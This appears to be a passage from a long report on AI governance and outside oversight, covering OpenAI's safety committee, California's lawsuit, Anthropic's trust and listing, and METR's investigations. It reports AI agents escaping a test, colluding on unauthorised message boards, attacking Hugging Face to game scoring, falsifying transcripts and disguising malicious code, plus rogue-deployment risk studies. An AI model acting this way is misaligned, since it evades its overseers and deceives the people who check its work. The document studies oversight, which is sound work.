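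The foundation is also less separate from the company than the agreement makes it look. Taylor testified that the two boards had the same members except for Kolter. In a dispute between the foundation and the company, mostly the same people would be on both sides. California's remedy is annual training, given by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers, in the duties that directors owe to each board. A stronger remedy, which Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists, is the requirement that a second director sit only on the foundation's board within a year. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one. It had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is an OpenAI customer.

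The committee also seems to have no staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, though it has hired people to give away money. Taylor described the foundation at the trial as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The committee therefore relies heavily on Kolter's own expertise. Depending on one person has the same drawbacks that limit Britain's adviser on ministers. Kolter also has less help than Microsoft, which is now entitled to place one employee inside OpenAI for every ten that OpenAI employs.

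### What the committee did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's best-known power, which is over releases, was of little use because the models responsible included one that OpenAI had not released. On paper, the committee also oversees safety during development, and a contract between the foundation and the company gives it a right to approve actions that affect safety. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions the right covers. Not For Private Gain also points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee was told about earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

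OpenAI then slowed down more than once. In August it paused some of its work on a new model, Astra, whose hacking abilities were approaching the highest level in its risk framework. In September it paused the training of its most advanced models after agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Jain works for the company, and the published explanation did not mention the committee.

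Kolter's committee may have demanded the decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, approved it or merely heard about it. Kolter has previously cited the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings, and there are good reasons not to publish a model's weaknesses. But OpenAI could say who made the decision without describing the weakness behind it. If the committee made it, the charter restrained the company at a real commercial cost. If the executives made it, they acted while politicians, rivals and their own researchers were all urging caution, so outsiders can learn little from it about what would happen under less pressure.

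OpenAI's written rules are not much clearer. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework does not reflect the committee's right to stop a release that the framework would permit. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

### California's lawsuit

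On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, the attorney general whose office had signed the agreement with OpenAI a year earlier, sued the company. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He calls the attack on Hugging Face entirely foreseeable, and Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him describing it as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

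Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Counting each of the 80 incidents as one violation would bring the total to $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. But the order matters much more than the fine, and a judge who granted it would presumably want someone to check that OpenAI complied.

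Bonta's office said it is suing under California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which apply to any business. His office had also negotiated regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and timely information about its operations. Yet according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, and his complaint says OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the meetings had not given the state enough information to judge whether the foundation was doing its job. California is suing both the company and the foundation, which the state had relied on to oversee OpenAI.

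### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation rather than putting a charity in charge. In 2023 the company announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees would gradually gain the power to elect most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic chose the first five trustees and said that they would elect their own successors to one-year terms. Investors and executives therefore have no vote on new trustees, although Anthropic said the trustees would consult the company.

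The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing and which the trustees cannot sell, so they neither gain nor lose when Anthropic's value changes. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, joined in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026. The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can elect and remove directors, who could then dismiss him.

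Anthropic filed a public prospectus for a stock-market listing in late October 2026. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but that director can join or leave only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

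Suppose the trustees want the board to halt a model that the founders want to release. The trust's three directors vote for the halt and the founders' three vote against, so the seventh decides. If the seventh sides with the founders, the trust loses 4–3 and cannot replace that director without the committee's consent. If the seat is empty, the founders can keep it empty by rejecting nominees, and a tied vote would not normally stop the executives from going ahead. The trust therefore cannot have a majority unless it and the founders agree on one person. The founders also need the trust's agreement to fill the seat, so each side can block the other's choice. Genoa's clans similarly had to accept a podestà who belonged to none of them, though the seventh director, unlike a podestà, does not have to leave after a year.

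### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have also long objected that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, as Anthropic disclosed when it announced the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust is supposed to restrain the company's leaders, but under these terms they can remove that restraint if their staff agree. The events at OpenAI show that staff may well agree when a board threatens both their leader and the value of their shares.

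Anthropic replied in 2023 that the trust was an experiment. It said that nobody had run a company this way before, that it wanted a way to correct mistakes, and that the majority required to override the trustees would rise as the trust's powers grew. The prospectus also argues for some flexibility in case circumstances change, and it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their financial reason to override the trustees. Trustees can also go wrong, and they would hold unchecked power if the company could never correct them. This is a reason to allow an override, but it does not explain why the people the trust supervises should have so large a share of the votes needed to use it.

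Another complaint is that the trustees may be unwilling to use their powers. The trust elected its first director in 2024 and its second in 2025, and neither the trust nor Anthropic has reported a case of the trust opposing the company's management. thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The membership of the board's safety and risk committee gives this view some support. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows from his own industry how to test a dangerous product before selling it, but unlike Kolter, neither man is an AI researcher.

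The absence of a public quarrel is weak evidence either way. The trustees may trust the founders and have little reason to oppose them, or they may get their way in private because they can block or remove directors. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told reporters that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its mission, even at shareholders' expense. The warning makes it harder for investors to complain later, but it does not oblige the directors to accept the cost.

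### What a listing changes

The listing is set to entrench the seven founders' control. They vote through a company called Founder LLC, whose one Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes. Public investors will have the remaining 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so they could not outvote the founders even if they all voted together. This protects the trust from investors who want faster growth, but makes it more dependent on the founders.

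Once most of the founders have gone and the Class F share lapses, directors will serve three-year terms. About a third of the terms will end each year, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once. In thezvi's reading, the trust will run Anthropic from that point.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominating committee, which must consent to the seventh director. She also chairs the board. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is the lead independent director.

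Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. In an unlisted company, they need at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reports for Anthropic. In a listed company, a $2 million stake is enough. A charity or a worried former employee with a stake that size could sue, but so could a fund that thinks the directors favor the public too much over profit.

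If Anthropic were publicly traded and withheld a model out of caution, employees could also see the value of their shares fall within minutes, and they could sell and leave more easily than OpenAI's staff could in 2023. OpenAI is reportedly planning its own listing for 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N shares and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

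### Information, leverage and durability

| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic, on the prospectus's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseers | The board chooses its own members | The foundation's board chooses its own members | The trustees choose their successors |
| Main power | Dismiss the chief executive | Appoint and remove directors, halt releases | Elect three directors of seven, nominate a fourth |
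| Access to information | Mostly through the chief executive | Kolter receives what the company's board receives | Mostly through directors |
| Who could defeat it in practice | Staff and Microsoft | Directors who sit on both boards | The founders together with employees |
| Who can enforce it from outside | Attorneys general | Attorneys general | Shareholders |

OpenAI's arrangement gives better access to information than Anthropic's, at least on paper. Kolter has a written right to see what the company's directors see about safety, and he can understand it. But that right will not help him if the executives do not tell the board that agents are escaping from tests. Anthropic's trustees are a step further from the information, since they choose the directors who question the executives.

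Neither body has much power over the staff. OpenAI's foundation now owns shares worth close to $200 billion, but it cannot use them to keep researchers from resigning. In a dispute, Anthropic's trustees would face seven founders who have stayed together since the company began and a workforce those founders hired. Some of them joined because of the company's promises about safety, so trustees who published strong evidence of danger might win their support. The directors who dismissed Altman published no such evidence.

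Money also limits what both bodies can do. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The payments fall due over years, and revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic could afford a short delay to one model. A long halt would leave it unable to pay its suppliers. Directors who ordered one would soon be negotiating with creditors, and the trust's charter gives the trust no authority over those creditors.

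OpenAI's commitments are harder to change than Anthropic's, because its agreement with California ends only if both sides consent in writing. Still, the foundation may give up its Class N shares, and most of the directors who would make that decision also sit on the company's board. Bonta would get 21 days' notice and could go to court. Anthropic has no comparable agreement with a public official. Its trust is weakest while the founders run the company and is due to gain power as they leave. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and the founders intend to still be at the company when that happens.

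## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee know mostly what the companies tell them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave three outside researchers much more direct evidence by letting them read what its AI systems had written while attacking Hugging Face.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that can work on a task by themselves for days, a series of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began looking for a way to cheat (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Many had exercises that a mistake had made impossible. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly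 to learn how the exercises were scored. OpenAI connected the activity to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed it the next day, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI, published a proposal on 28 July for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. METR wanted investigators to find out what had motivated the agents and how training had produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A day later, METR had an agreement with OpenAI, which had asked it and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to analyse the attack.

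The team had three members. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR. According to METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt worked for Redwood and took part under a contract with METR, which is why some accounts call him a METR contractor and others call him Redwood's chief scientist.

The agreement set seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the exercises had contributed. The team was not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. On 5 August, a week after the agreement, it disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and had broken into more of its own systems after 13 July, but the investigation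 still excluded these events. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had some warning. The team could therefore describe the attack in detail but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991 had a similar problem, because their reports were accurate but covered only a part of the country that Iraq had chosen.

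OpenAI planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. The team asked for more. By the last day it had about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2-million-entry log of the main message board, but hardly any time to read them. In its first draft, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited it back on 5 August.

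On that visit the researchers tested how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the log, of which 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. The researchers warned in their second draft that they might have missed important events, and OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to a particular action and six more to an agent in the transcripts.

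Other monitors could copy this test, because it shows when a set of documents is selective without requiring anyone to prove bad faith. The test needs one fairly complete record to sample from, and here that record also came from OpenAI. OpenAI may have agreed to provide more data partly because the published warning would have embarrassed it if it had refused.

The team could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. It spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

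### Who paid and who could edit

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. It had recently raised commitments of around $71 million, according to CNBC (2026), so it did not need OpenAI's money. METR therefore avoided the problem Gujarat's pollution auditors had when the firms they audited paid them, but it still needed OpenAI to grant it access for future investigations.

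METR was not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public except an outline of the investigation's scope and terms. It also commented on successive drafts between 2 and 24 August, and the team changed emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

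The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the team's conclusions. Readers therefore learn whether the team, which saw the redacted material, thinks it matters. They still have to trust the team's judgement, which OpenAI's comments may have influenced.

The 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Neither METR nor Redwood had seen OpenAI's account beforehand or had a mandate to check it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says OpenAI had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings.

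The outside report changed the public story. Early coverage had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions. Based on the transcripts, they seemed to be looking more for ways to fool the scoring system, partly because many already believed their exercises had no solution. The team also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, all apparently as small tests.

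A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. The commenter praised the authors but blamed OpenAI's terms, and wanted AI companies to face investigators with the same access and editorial freedom as the American board that investigates plane crashes. That is a fair standard for a serious accident, but no law gave METR such powers in July, and the realistic alternative was an account written by OpenAI alone.

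### A record too long to read

The team had three people and six days, and the final set had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript and nearly a century of full-time work to read them all.

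It therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The researchers chose twelve kinds of behaviour to look for, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. For each one, the model went through every transcript, listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up what they found. OpenAI limited the speed of this work, at first to 40 million tokens a minute and later to 400 million.

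The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the researchers to read properly. The researchers had little time to review the results of three of the twelve searches, including the latest one on how agents evaded security checks. Greenblatt later described the output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

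Some of the errors were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Other errors looked more like capture. In one transcript, an agent had sent malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

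Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise the evidence, although it had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. They did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

Spot checks by people help catch common mistakes but do much less to catch rare, serious ones. Suppose that three of the 1,300 transcripts contained an agent's plan to deceive OpenAI's staff. If people read 50 random transcripts in full, they would have about an 11% chance of picking at least one of the three. At 150 hours per transcript, the reading would take one person almost four years. A second AI reader improves the odds only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and another copy of the same model may not. A rival developer's model might be better, but OpenAI probably wouldn't want to send its secrets to a competitor.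 The team could perhaps run a freely available model on OpenAI's premises instead, if one were good enough.

### How much an overseer has to understand

Rost argued in 2026 that governance assumes that overseers can roughly understand those they oversee. Most of the monitors described so far met this condition. Bank examiners can follow a loan file, and the inspectors in Iraq knew what a uranium separation magnet was for. If the gap in understanding became wide enough, a monitor with complete access, perfect independence and the backing of a court could still be unable to tell a true explanation from a false one. The chance of recognising a violation would then fall towards zero, and so would the whole product in the multiplication set out earlier.

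The word "roughly" is the difficulty. Monitors often know less than the people they examine but can still do their job by checking results. Gujarat's technicians could measure what came out of a textile mill's pipe without knowing how to run the mill. Monitors can also look for contradictions, as the inspectors in Iraq did with the electricity supply at Tarmiya. But these methods work best when the evidence is hard to alter, and OpenAI's agents were practising how to alter theirs.

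The investigation only partly supports Rost's argument. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors. So the team was mainly short of time, and more people or a longer stay would have helped. But there were early signs of the deeper problem. Agents seemed to understand one another's messages even when these contained too little context for a person to follow, and the researchers admitted they did not know what some phrases meant.

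### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its inquiry had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

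The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

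The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. In September, OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* names the outsider as Greenblatt, but The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* says the original report did not identify anyone.

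OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or shown any evidence that they leaked it. Someone leaking secrets would probably use disappearing messages, but many people use them out of ordinary caution. The two accounts may also overlap, since Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have used a channel that OpenAI had not approved. If someone did pass on model designs, OpenAI had a legitimate grievance, because companies will not admit monitors who receive secrets through unauthorized channels.

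### Why outsiders need people inside

The investigators relied on OpenAI's staff for information as well as files. Several researchers told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period that OpenAI had allowed the investigators to study. Another said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed instructions from strangers. An outsider could easily have missed both points or not known to ask about them. The Fed's examiners at Goldman Sachs likewise knew about the Santander deal because Goldman had told them.

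An employee who volunteers such information risks her job for little personal gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her job is worth 100 to her and telling an investigator about a problem is worth 2. She will speak only if she thinks the chance of losing her job is below 2%. If the dismissals raise her estimate from 1% to 3%, she keeps quiet. In Tirole's model, the person with something to hide had to pay for silence, but here employees stay silent without payment, even if the company doesn't want them to.

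Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, the dismissals can frighten their colleagues, who know only that people who worked with METR lost their jobs. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about phone searches, according to CNBC. Wang feared that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was going on. Both have an interest in this account, and it is hard to confirm because frightened employees seldom give interviews.

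OpenAI's history may make its employees less willing to talk to outside investigators. In 2024 it dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak, though he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew.

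The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. It did not, and in November it named METR as one of four outside assessors. But in many cases OpenAI can choose which employees the assessors speak to, which makes it easy to work out who said what. Staff would be harder to identify if assessors interviewed them at random, without a manager present, though private interviews alone may not be enough, as Blix found in Iraq.

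Clearer rules would also help. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. A written list of forbidden subjects and approved channels would let an employee answer an investigator's question without guessing whether she might be fired for it, and would make a real leak easier to prove. OpenAI could also show its evidence for the dismissals to someone both sides accept, who would publish only whether the evidence justified them. OpenAI's designs would stay secret, and its remaining staff would know whether their colleagues were fired for talking to METR.

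## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators stay much longer and see roughly what an employee sees. The industry calls them embedded evaluators. METR has since placed six people at Anthropic, while OpenAI has made narrower agreements with four organisations, including METR.

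### METR's earlier work with the companies

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in 2023. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, correcting some people's belief that it had audited the models. All the work was under nondisclosure agreements, so METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4. Fine-tuning, or further training on particular tasks, can bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss. They also never had access to the final version, which had improved on some of the weaknesses that limited earlier versions.

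By October 2025 METR had more access and could publish its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique, interviewed key employees, and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An early draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's points. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

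METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's report with the original and judged the redactions small and reasonable, which gave readers an outside opinion on passages they could not see. But METR was checking an argument that Anthropic had written, and METR depended on Anthropic to answer its questions.

METR (2026) was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, writing in a review that May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, which is some evidence that METR could criticise the company without losing access. METR has also tested the software that AI companies use to monitor their own agents.

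In the same month METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop. Each company supplied its most capable internal model and private information about how it used and monitored AI. No company could block the report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing.

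Any company could also withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left. Companies could redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these terms, and it later acknowledged the same influence on the Hugging Face investigation. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. One reader commented under the report that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

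### Pledges and negotiations

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on AI developers to slow down. The first step he proposed was to admit embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, with "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

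On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry it is evaluating. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that the same announcement says pooled or government funding would be better. Gujarat's auditors became more honest after a similar change in funding, but researchers also introduced random assignment and repeat measurements there.

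METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But AI companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

The pledges did not specify what an evaluator could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control because they feared losing trade secrets. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. An employee who watched the evaluators would also learn which problems they were pursuing, so the company could prepare its answers.

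By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. It told Reuters that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports and would redact only confidential information. A broad enough right to redact has much the same effect as a right of approval, because an evaluator who has to remove all the evidence can publish only unsupported conclusions.

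METR set out its own terms on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. For experiments on unreleased models, it also wanted the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that this included the code for training models and the company's simulation tools. With such access, an evaluator who doubts a company's test result can rerun the test with different settings.

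### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Six METR employees have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

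The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Architecture can matter for safety, for example if it affects how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because METR also works with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The team also cannot share what it learns with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

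Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, these include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, which are also off limits to the METR team. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it may say so in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic would then have to defend its decision.

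METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow subject and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

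Anthropic can reasonably want to know an evaluator before trusting it with secrets. But because the company decides promotions, an evaluator in the lowest tier who hopes to move up has a reason to write an agreeable first report. An outside body could remove that conflict by deciding promotions on published criteria, such as an evaluator's security record and technical skill.

Anthropic admits that its comparison with resident bank examiners is imperfect. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic. He says six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The New York Fed's teams had 12 to 40 people per firm, and banks must admit them by law, whereas Anthropic chose and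 invited METR. Daily contact could also lead the METR team to adopt its hosts' outlook, as it did with some bank examiners.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project behind them started before the October agreement, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, described it as separate from the embedded evaluators. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

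METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

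METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This figure deserves caution because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a survey of its staff.

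The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contradicted Anthropic more directly. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then. It also said the public version of the company's August risk report understated how much research was accelerating. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market and had just called for the industry to slow down, so it had little to gain from either finding.

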